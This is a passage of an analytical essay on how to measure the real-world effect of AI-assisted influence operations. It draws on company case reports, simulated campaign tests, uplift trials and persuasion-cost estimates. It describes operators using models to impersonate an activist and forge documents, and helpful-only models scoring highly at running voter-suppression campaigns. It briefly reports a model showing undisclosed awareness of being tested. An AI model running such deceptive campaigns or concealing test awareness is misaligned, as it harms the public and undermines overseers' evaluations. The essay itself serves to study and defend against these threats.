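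Engagement is an uncertain measure of reach, because a person can watch a whole video and absorb its argument without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, with AI voiceovers, that gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but hardly any genuine comments. They count this as a failure to engage people, but even if only a tenth of the views came from real people, those people watched the videos 12 million times. On other channels, AI imitations of celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey praised India. The voices were easy to recognise as synthetic, but the view counts still rose.

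### Audiences that came with the outlet

Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. It banned four accounts whose users wrote or edited copy with Claude for Russian state outlets, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. Some of this work helped spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the country's 2025 election. The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that aired.

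These outlets had professional editors and an audience before they used Claude, so not all of their reach can be attributed to AI. Claude mainly helped individual employees produce more. Anthropic doesn't know what share of the outlets' output passed through the model, and much of it would presumably have appeared anyway. Still, the size of their existing audience didn't depend on whether people could tell that AI had helped with the copy.

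In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital. According to the project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created and funded the station. The scripts favoured Russia and attacked France, and the operator presented them as the work of a local newsroom. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, the highest of the eight ratings in its report.

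Operators without an audience of their own can reach one by placing articles in existing news outlets. The African campaign that OpenAI placed in Category Four published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. The operators had to satisfy a few editors rather than attract thousands of followers. Regional news sites also appear to have published some articles from a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions each.

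The operation with the highest rating used AI for little of what it published. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the campaign was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, and the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. If so, even readers who could always recognise AI text would not have flagged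 that research.

### The argument that attention is the bottleneck

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, give the fullest sceptical account of why AI content so often fails. They conclude that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than traditional influences such as politicians' own lies, although many people had predicted that AI would flood voters with convincing fakes.

They argue that a flood of AI misinformation can do damage only if AI helps producers of false content more than producers of reliable content, people see the false content, and it persuades them. They call getting people's attention "the main bottleneck". Voters in an election already receive more messages than they can take in. An extra article mostly competes with millions of others, and most people get their political news from a few sources they trust.

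Demand also limits operations. Research tends to find that most people see little misinformation and a small, motivated group sees a lot, largely because its members look for it. Simon and Altay point out that these people already have plenty to read, so producing more misinformation doesn't mean anyone will consume more.

They also question whether better quality would help. Photoshop has been available for decades, yet people who spread falsehoods still often use an old photograph with a false caption, or make something up. Such material is good enough for an audience that cares about the story it supports. The source matters more than the production quality. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a well-made one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make people trust the stranger.

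If this is right, it weakens the warning about undetectable models, because such a model adds little for an operator with no audience. But it doesn't justify the reassurance that detectable content poses little risk. On Simon and Altay's account, many operations do little harm whether or not people can spot their content, while an operator with an audience can do harm with crude material. When an operation did little harm, the cause would then be its lack of readers rather than people's ability to detect its content.

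Simon and Altay's argument is strongest for mass persuasion in democratic elections, the case they had in mind. They support it with an experiment in which about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. They accept that AI content might matter more where people have little other information. They say less about operators who rely on a trusted source's credibility. The invented Dr Godsin didn't need to win readers' trust, because readers already trusted the newspapers that printed him.

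### Operations that depend on seeming genuine

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but not those that work by building relationships or joining a community. The latter may need to reach only a few people, and fooling those people may matter a great deal.

Anthropic describes a case it links to an Iranian opposition group. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to imitate him in live conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic put the wider operation in Category Two, which seems a poor guide to the harm it could do to a contact who confided in the impersonator.

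If the contacts had noticed the deception, they would presumably have stopped talking, so E_r would be close to zero. Human detectability is therefore relevant here, but the useful test would be whether people who know the activist can tell that he didn't write the messages. A survey asking strangers to sort messages into human and AI wouldn't measure that, much as it doesn't with cloned voices.

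Forged documents also have to look authentic. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk. Like a recording of a bribe, a leaked document loses most of its value if journalists can see that it is fake.

Operators seem to think that detectability matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe users who asked for text that wouldn't read as AI-written, including the people behind the African articles and the Central African radio scripts. Operators presumably know something about their work, so this is evidence against dismissing human detection. But they may be more worried about editors, detection software or their own managers than about ordinary readers, and they may be mistaken. A Ghanaian news website published one article even though an attempt to disguise its origin had left the text garbled.

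The intended audience matters too. An operator in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 300 false stories for videos aimed at rural supporters of one party, many of whom could not read well. The operator noted that "no one knows the news is fake." Anthropic found matching videos on three platforms but no sign that they spread further. A test on educated, English-speaking survey participants would be weak evidence of whether this audience could spot the fakes.

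### What the case reports leave out

These reports cover only operations that were caught. If investigators catch convincing operations less often than crude ones, the reports would make AI-assisted operations look clumsier than they are. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 operations are running, 80 crude and 20 convincing, and that investigators expose half of the crude ones but only a tenth of the convincing ones. The published record would then contain 40 crude operations and two convincing ones, and a reader would conclude that about 5% of operations are convincing, when the true figure is 20%.

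The bias can also work the other way. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so dull failures may be missing. AI companies also see operators preparing material before anyone has read it. If a company stops a campaign at that stage, the campaign reaches no one, but that is not evidence that it would have failed if left alone.

AI companies see only what happens on their own models. The Chinese law enforcement user described teams that ran downloadable models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where no developer can read the prompts. Anthropic also cannot track text once it leaves its platform, so it has to rely on public sources and information from other companies to find out what happened to it.

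The companies are also reporting on their own products. They benefit from finding operations, which makes them look vigilant, and from concluding that those operations had little effect, which makes their products look less harmful. In June OpenAI was also writing about its own critics, because one network it linked to the tariff campaign was spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Outsiders can check the public posts but not the private prompts that connect them. Graphika reached a similar conclusion about reach, which is some reassurance because a firm that sells intelligence on online threats has no obvious reason to play them down.

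Operators' own claims deserve even less trust, because people who write progress reports for a manager or client have an incentive to exaggerate. In the Malaysian operation, the operators' dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but their system was built to inflate such numbers, and one request was for a million artificial views. Artificial views can inflate any view count, including the 120 million for the YouTube channels.

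Even an accurate count of real viewers would measure only R. Nobody surveyed the people who saw the popular Rybar tweet, so we can't know whether it changed anyone's mind, confirmed what people already thought or went unnoticed. The reports also don't show what operators would have done without AI. They can't cover unreleased models, which is why some developers run simulated campaigns. The case reports are therefore good evidence that large output and human-sounding text don't guarantee an audience, but much weaker evidence that AI-assisted operations are harmless.

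### How investigators find operations

Investigators usually identify an operation by its behaviour and infrastructure rather than by recognising AI text. The French agency's network attracted attention on 11 September 2025, when its supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which let Anthropic connect about 70 of them to one operator. A visitor who read only one article would have seen neither pattern.

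Other evidence would also have exposed these campaigns if human authors had written every word. In the campaign about the alleged cult leader, a Facebook page that gave an editorial address in Argentina had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI connected the accounts in its June investigation partly because they promoted one another's posts and quoted the same tweet within a few hours. It also searched Norwegian research records for Dr Godsin and found no trace of him.

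Of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's report, two began with outside tips, one from the organisations investigating Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations. By its account, none started with a member of the public noticing that something looked AI-made. User reports may still be useful on social media, but these cases don't support the idea that operations are removed because ordinary viewers spot AI content.

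Using AI can make an operation easier to find, because the company that provides the AI can match a post to the prompt that produced it, even when the post looks entirely human. OpenAI's August investigation of the International Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from other people's work. The posts drew few views, though related Telegram channels mostly had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

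When operators run models themselves, investigators cannot see the prompts and must rely more on the text. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets in a pro-Russian campaign. A language model searched the articles for instructions or comments that the writing model had left in by mistake, and found some on 50 of the sites. The counts add up to 238 articles, or 9% of the total. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the ordinary press.

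Some of the leftover AI text was visible to ordinary readers. In one published article, the model had appended a ten-point checklist confirming that it had condemned the French president and written positively about Vladimir Putin. Readers who noticed the checklist could tell that an AI had written the article and what the operators wanted them to think.

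## Measures that fit the way an operation works

Because case reports can't cover unreleased models, developers need other ways to judge what operators could do with them. Besides detection tests, they can run simulated campaigns, compare people who have the model with people who don't, estimate what it costs to persuade one person, and measure how far a story spreads. The right choice depends on the threat model, a specific account of who would harm whom, by what steps and with what resources.

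### Simulated campaigns and capability tiers

The September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. For the campaign test, Anthropic connected the model to a simulation of several social media platforms and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The model could create or acquire accounts, post from them and track how the posts performed. The simulation sometimes banned accounts or limited their activity, as real platforms do, to test whether the model could adapt and continue the campaign.

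In the voter suppression scenario, the model had to imitate a grassroots movement in order to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the domestic polarisation scenario, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differed in the number of fake personas, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. It reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

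The normally trained model refused both tasks. Anthropic therefore measured the underlying ability with a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested earlier models the same way.

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
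| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swap places between the two scenarios, but each score is the median of only eight attempts, so a half-point gap means little. Mythos 5.1's 5.5-point lead in the voter suppression scenario is harder to attribute to chance.

Anthropic uses the results to judge which of two capability tiers a model has reached. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust without help, and to change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

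Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive. One reason was that the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate models near the threshold. The other was that Claude models played the social media users, so Anthropic can't learn from the test whether a person would come to trust the model or whether a change of belief would last.

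Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, rejects this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. He argues that a saturated test is a reason to build a better one, and that Anthropic should treat the model as Tier 2 until it can show otherwise. This seems right as a rule for decisions, even if Anthropic is also right that Tier 2 capability hasn't been shown. If a test with simulated users can never establish that a model is in Tier 2, it can only clear the model or leave the question open, and a company that runs it needs to decide beforehand what to do if the question stays open. Anthropic says it is improving its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test.

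The refusals offer some protection in the meantime, but both scenarios blatantly violated Anthropic's rules, and a real operator might ask for help in smaller, more innocent-looking pieces. Mowshowitz points out that in a separate test, the rate of safe responses on influence operations fell from 79% for Fable 5 to 65% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, also did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about influence operations.

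In the simulated campaigns, the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still covers influence operations. Anthropic's earliest results, published in April in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), give the share of tasks completed instead of points out of 32, so they can't be compared with the scores above to measure how much models improved between April and September. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic thought both models would still need substantial human direction.

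A campaign test measures skills that a detection test does not, such as recovering from a ban or keeping dozens of personas consistent. It should still include human detection, because a Tier 2 model must change beliefs without the target's awareness. But the relevant question for the target would be whether they realised somebody was steering them, rather than whether an AI wrote the text.

### What simulated audiences can and can't show

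Anthropic's score measures how well the model executes a campaign, not how much the simulated users change their minds. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that measures both activity and opinion. It takes a campaign through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. A language model chooses the actions of the operators and the "civilians". Each civilian has a persona, a set of accounts they follow and an opinion from 0 to 10 on the campaign's topic.

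A post can't affect civilians who never encounter it. When a civilian does encounter one, a language model acts as judge and rates how relevant and persuasive the post is. The program then works out how far the civilian's opinion moves:

change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weighting × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

Because the factors multiply, a post from a source that the civilian doesn't trust at all has no effect. The repetition weight falls each time a civilian sees the same item again, down to a fixed minimum. No factor represents whether the civilian recognises the post as AI-made. A researcher could represent this by lowering trust in the source, but would need experiments on people to determine how much to lower it. The researcher could then use the simulation to work out what follows from an assumption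 about detection, but not to test the assumption.

To separate the campaign's effect from ordinary drift, Olejnik and colleagues ran the same simulated population with and without operators. They call the difference directional lift:

lift = (final opinion − initial opinion, with operators) − (final opinion − initial opinion, without operators)

They reverse the sign if the campaign is meant to lower the number. Each experiment had 13 pairs of runs, with 10,000 civilians in each run and 1,000 operators in the runs that included a campaign. One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three results were statistically significant, but this only means that the simulator produces consistent results. More runs would make the estimates more precise, but they wouldn't make the simulated civilians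 more realistic.

About half the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator's account. Most of the real operations in the case reports did much worse, which is unsurprising because one account in eleven in the simulation belongs to an operator. The simulation therefore makes this step easier than it is for real campaigns, which most often fail here. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They see the simulator as a way to make assumptions explicit and vary them one at a time, for example by changing how the feed selects posts while keeping the campaign the same.

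The simulation also illustrates why one outcome can't be used to measure another. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, but at the end of the campaign about 2.9% of the civilians' own posts were about trust in Russia and only 1.0% were about eating insects. An evaluator who judged the campaign by what people posted about would have thought the Russia half was nearly three times as successful as the insect half.

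Some evaluators simulate a single conversation instead of a whole platform. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), language models tried to change the opinion of a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. Using the same voter throughout makes the models easier to compare, but any quirk of o4-mini, such as a tendency to concede well-made points, affects every result. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such tests are not enough to measure manipulation, because an attempt succeeds only if a human changes their view.

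### Trials of uplift

A trial measures uplift by assigning people at random to work with or without the model:

uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

Much of the practical experience with these trials comes from biology and chemistry, where evaluators worry that a model could help somebody make a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is hard to define in general but much clearer with an explicit threat model of the actor's motives and resources. Uplift in propaganda also depends on the actor. With a model's help, a lone activist might go from running three fake accounts to 200. The marketing firm in the cable campaign already runs 200 with a dozen employees, so the model might save it money without changing what voters see.

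To test the firm's uplift, an evaluator could recruit marketing workers, put them in teams and give each team a week to run accounts for a set of invented local residents on a simulated platform. Half the teams would have the new model, and the others would have only existing tools. The laboratory study recommends measuring success at several points rather than only at the end, so the evaluator could record the hours each team spends on each persona, the number of accounts that survive the platform's checks, and the effect of the posts on the opinions of a separate group of volunteers. If teams with the model wrote ten times as many posts but no more of their accounts survived, the evaluator would know that writing wasn't what held the operation back.

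This trial could also test detection by asking the volunteers which accounts seemed fake. The evaluator could then compare the answers for the two sets of teams. That would be more informative than a detection score for the model alone, since tired employees who each write as 15 different fishermen may also seem fake.

The result depends heavily on what the control group is allowed to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that researchers often give the control group internet access but no AI. Search engines now include AI, so this group still has some access to it. Participants may also use a commercial chatbot in the evening, especially if the researchers pay a bonus for good results.

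Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in what an operator can do. Suppose each of five successive releases lets an operator do 10% more than the one before. A developer who always uses the previous release as the baseline would report five small increases, but the total increase would be 1.1⁵ − 1, or about 61%. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about biology tests, in which each new model seems only modestly better than the last. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

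Participants always know whether they have the model, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that people's expectations could therefore have biased its results. Claude Opus 4 also came out halfway through that study. The researchers let participants use it, but only 11% did, with no significant effect on the results. Because models change every few months, any long trial is likely to face the same choice between adding new models and keeping the test conditions constant.

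A task can also be too easy to show uplift. The laboratory study mentions a protocol that volunteers mostly managed to complete without AI, which leaves little room for a model to help. It suggests adding obstacles that fit the threat model, such as a time limit. Most people can write 20 political tweets in an afternoon, so a trial of that task would probably find little uplift from any model. Keeping up 200 distinct personas for a month would be a better test.

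An easier method is to give everyone the model and ask what they could have done without it. Mowshowitz quotes results from a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is some evidence of uplift, but people may misjudge how long they would have needed for work they never tried without it.

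Even a good trial may not measure effects on public opinion. According to the summary of DiResta (2026) in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns influence the public is still in question. A trial with marketing teams could measure quantity and quality fairly directly. To learn about opinion, the evaluator must also show the teams' posts to people and find out whether anyone will look at them.

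### Cost per persuaded person

Campaign managers often reduce persuasion to a price. For an operator who contacts strangers and tries to start a conversation, a simple version that ignores set-up costs is:

cost per persuaded person = (cost of contacting one person ÷ share who respond + cost of each conversation) ÷ share of those people who are persuaded

The share persuaded is the increase in support compared with a control group. Suppose that it costs 5 cents to put a message in front of somebody, 1% of people respond, each conversation costs 20 cents and 10% of those who talk are persuaded. The cost is then ($0.05 ÷ 0.01 + $0.20) ÷ 0.10, or $52. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

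| Change | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|
| None | $52 |
| Conversations cost nothing | $50 |
| 2% of people respond | $27 |
| 20% of those who talk are persuaded | $26 |
| 0.5% of people respond | $102 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why cheaper text may matter little if getting people's attention is expensive. Detectability affects the cost only if it changes how often people respond or how persuasive they find the messages. If recognizing an AI cut responses from 1% to 0.5%, the cost would double. If people ignored half as many messages when they couldn't tell that an AI had sent them, responses would rise from 1% to just over 50%, and the cost would fall sharply.

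A response rate near 50% is unrealistic for messages from strangers, so the plausible effect of detection on cost is much closer to the doubling.

The published estimates come from Chen and colleagues, who also ran the Meta advertising test described earlier. They put the cost of persuading one American voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. In one of their experiments, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, so most of the real-world uncertainty is about the cost of getting people's attention.

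A lower price doesn't mean an operator could persuade more people. Chen and colleagues point out that campaigns can expand their advertising much more easily than they can find more people willing to talk to a chatbot. They concluded that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democratic societies but might become one. Their experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old, and newer models have been more persuasive in other trials. Under the formula, doubling the share of people persuaded halves the cost.

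An evaluator of influence operations needs to compare the same operator's costs with and without the model to measure uplift in dollars. The comparison with traditional campaigning doesn't quite provide this, because a covert operator's costs may be different. It may pay almost nothing to contact people who already follow its accounts, or may pay repeatedly to replace accounts that platforms ban.

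Regardless of the operator, the share of people persuaded has to be estimated from measured changes in opinion. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing its assessment of an earlier model, o1, mainly on how persuasive raters thought its messages were. Citing other research, they say such impressions rarely correlate with actual effects. Like detectability, perceived persuasiveness is a convenient proxy, and it has a similar weakness because people report what they notice about a message rather than how it affects them.

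### Persistence

Lasting persuasion costs more because effects fade. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, leaving about 57%. The video's effect fell at nearly the same rate, from 0.349 to 0.196. Dividing the $52 in the invented example by 0.57 gives about $91 for each person still persuaded five weeks later.

One follow-up isn't enough to predict the rest of the decline. If the chatbot's effect had kept shrinking by 43% every five weeks, less than 1% of it would have remained after ten months. In the ten-month follow-up described earlier, about 15% remained. The models and topics were different, but the gap suggests that persuasion may fade quickly at first and more slowly later. An evaluator worried about long campaigns should contact participants at least twice, perhaps after one month and again after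 six.

### Reach and share of conversation

A developer can't measure reach before releasing a model, because reach depends mostly on the operator's accounts and contacts. After release, investigators can count an operation's views or use the Breakout Scale to rate how far it spread. Researchers at Clemson University have also tried measuring how much of a public conversation an operation takes over.

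Clemson researchers Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill explained the method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They followed 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. The stories claimed that he or his wife had made extravagant purchases, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The campaign planted each story online, paid influencers to repeat it to people inclined to believe it, and relied on those people to spread it further, a process the researchers call narrative laundering.

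Hardly anyone had used words such as "Cartier" in connection with Zelenskyy before the stories appeared. The researchers could therefore count how many posts on X mentioned him, count how many also contained the telltale word, and compare the share before and after:

share of conversation = posts that mention Zelenskyy and the telltale word ÷ all posts that mention Zelenskyy

On average, a story accounted for about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. Linvill says any marketing company would be proud of that. He argues that the campaign was trying to change what people talked about rather than what they believed. He thinks this can be just as powerful, partly because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion.

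The method needs only post counts, which is useful now that X makes its data harder to obtain. It wouldn't work for a campaign that repeats familiar complaints in familiar words. The 8% share of posts could overstate what a typical story achieves, because the 11 stories were unusually well documented and stories that failed immediately may have been documented less. That share also doesn't show that anybody changed their mind about Zelenskyy.

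This measure complicates the reassurance, though, because a simple count of posts includes people who share the Cartier story to mock it. If the aim is to get people talking about Zelenskyy and jewellery, a reader who spots the fake and writes an angry post about it still adds to the campaign's total.

### Which measure for which threat

The following table is the author's synthesis. No source proposes these pairings, and the entries on human detection are judgements based on the evidence rather than measurements.

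| Threat model | Step that limits the operator | Most useful measure | Role of human detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass posting by fake personas | Keeping accounts online long enough to gain real readers | Uplift trial on a simulated platform, then real reach after release | Small; show people whole feeds, not single posts |
| Deepfake released just before a vote | Getting people to accept a recording before anyone can refute it | Experiment on the best fakes, with unwarned, warned and unexposed groups | Large, if viewers aren't told to look for fakes and false alarms count |
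| One-to-one persuasion | Getting strangers to start and continue a conversation | Cost per persuaded person, with later follow-ups | Small for arguments; large if the AI impersonates someone the target knows |
| Fake local news | Borrowing an audience from trusted outlets or influencers | Share of conversation, and how often editors accept the articles | Moderate for editors, small for readers |

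Human detection matters most for the late deepfake because it works immediately, while a fact-check takes time. Suppose that 1,000,000 people see a fake confession, which moves those who believe it by 2 points. If about 37% of the effect survives recognition, as in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, the fake moves people who know about it by 0.74 points. The total effect is 2,000,000 points if nobody realises that it is fake. If journalists expose it after 600,000 people have watched, and everyone who watches later knows about the exposure, the total is:

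(600,000 × 2) + (400,000 × 0.74) = 1,496,000

If instead 80% of viewers recognise the fake for themselves from the start, the total is:

1,000,000 × [(0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 0.74)] = 992,000

In this invented case, viewers' own judgement removes about half of the effect and the fact-check about a quarter, so a developer of a video model would have good reason to run a detection test. The test should use clips that an operator would select and show them to people who aren't expecting a fake. The developer shouldn't assume that clips viewers recognise as fake are harmless.

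For mass posting, a voter's judgment of a single post is much less useful. An evaluator might still ask volunteers to read a whole feed and say whether any of the accounts seem to be working together. Unlike the usual test, this gives people a chance to notice identical wording or suspicious timing.

One-to-one persuasion includes both chatbots that argue openly and impersonators like the one that imitated the activist on Telegram. An operator could use the same model for both, so a single detectability score for "persuasion" would misrepresent at least one of them.

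With fake local news, the important readers may be a few editors. An evaluator could ask consenting editors to choose from submissions that include some invented articles and authors. This would test both whether they recognise AI prose and whether they check that an author exists. Checking the author is probably the better defence, since it also catches human-written articles credited to invented experts.

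### Cost, ethics and realism

All of these measures cost more than asking 100 people to sort pictures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports inviting over 7,000 people to an uplift trial. More than 2,000 registered, and vetting them and assigning them to groups produced 527 usable teams. A small developer couldn't run a trial of that size for every release.

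Trials of influence operations should be somewhat cheaper, because the researchers don't need people with specialised scientific training. Developers can also run the cheapest tests first. A simulated campaign costs little once somebody has built the platform, and a model that can't complete one may not need a trial with human teams. It makes sense to spend the most on models that developers intend to publish for download, because they can't withdraw those models if the cheap tests turn out to be wrong. A developer that keeps control of its model can learn more from monitoring after release.

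The ethical objection is that researchers have to manipulate people to find out whether a model can. Akbulut and colleagues accept that causing participants real harm would be indefensible. That makes some legal definitions hard to test directly, since the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The researchers instead measured smaller changes in belief and behaviour as indicators. An ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants received a video and written explanation, then took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it.

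Such explanations are corrections, and the experiments on known fakes suggest that some of a false claim's effect can persist after a correction. Researchers who test deepfakes can limit the damage by inventing the politician, as Clark and Lewandowsky did, although people may be easier to influence about somebody they have never heard of. Reach is harder to study ethically, because a developer that ran a secret campaign on a real platform to measure its spread would be running an influence operation. It could instead ask volunteers to install a modified feed, or examine operations that others have already run.

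Critics can also object that none of these settings is realistic, because they use simulated users instead of voters, or paid participants instead of people glancing at their phones. The model may also behave differently if it detects that the platform is fake. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.1 was aware of being tested but didn't say so. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between Britain, the United States and India, and warn that results from one region may not hold in another.

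These problems affect absolute numbers more than comparisons. If every model faces the same simulated users, the users' biases may partly cancel out when an evaluator compares models, unless one model is especially good at persuading simulated users. The biases don't cancel out in an absolute estimate, such as a claim that a model would persuade 3% of a country's voters.

Evaluators could also check simulations against real cases. Olejnik and colleagues say that any claim about the outside world would require calibration and comparison with real observations. Using the Clemson figures, researchers could give a simulator the 11 Zelenskyy stories and a realistic number of influencers, then see whether the stories take up about 8% of the simulated conversation in the following week. A simulator that produced 40% would clearly overestimate the operators' success. Even if the result were 8%, that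 would be one test on one platform, and researchers would still need to check whether the simulator could predict which stories nobody would repeat.
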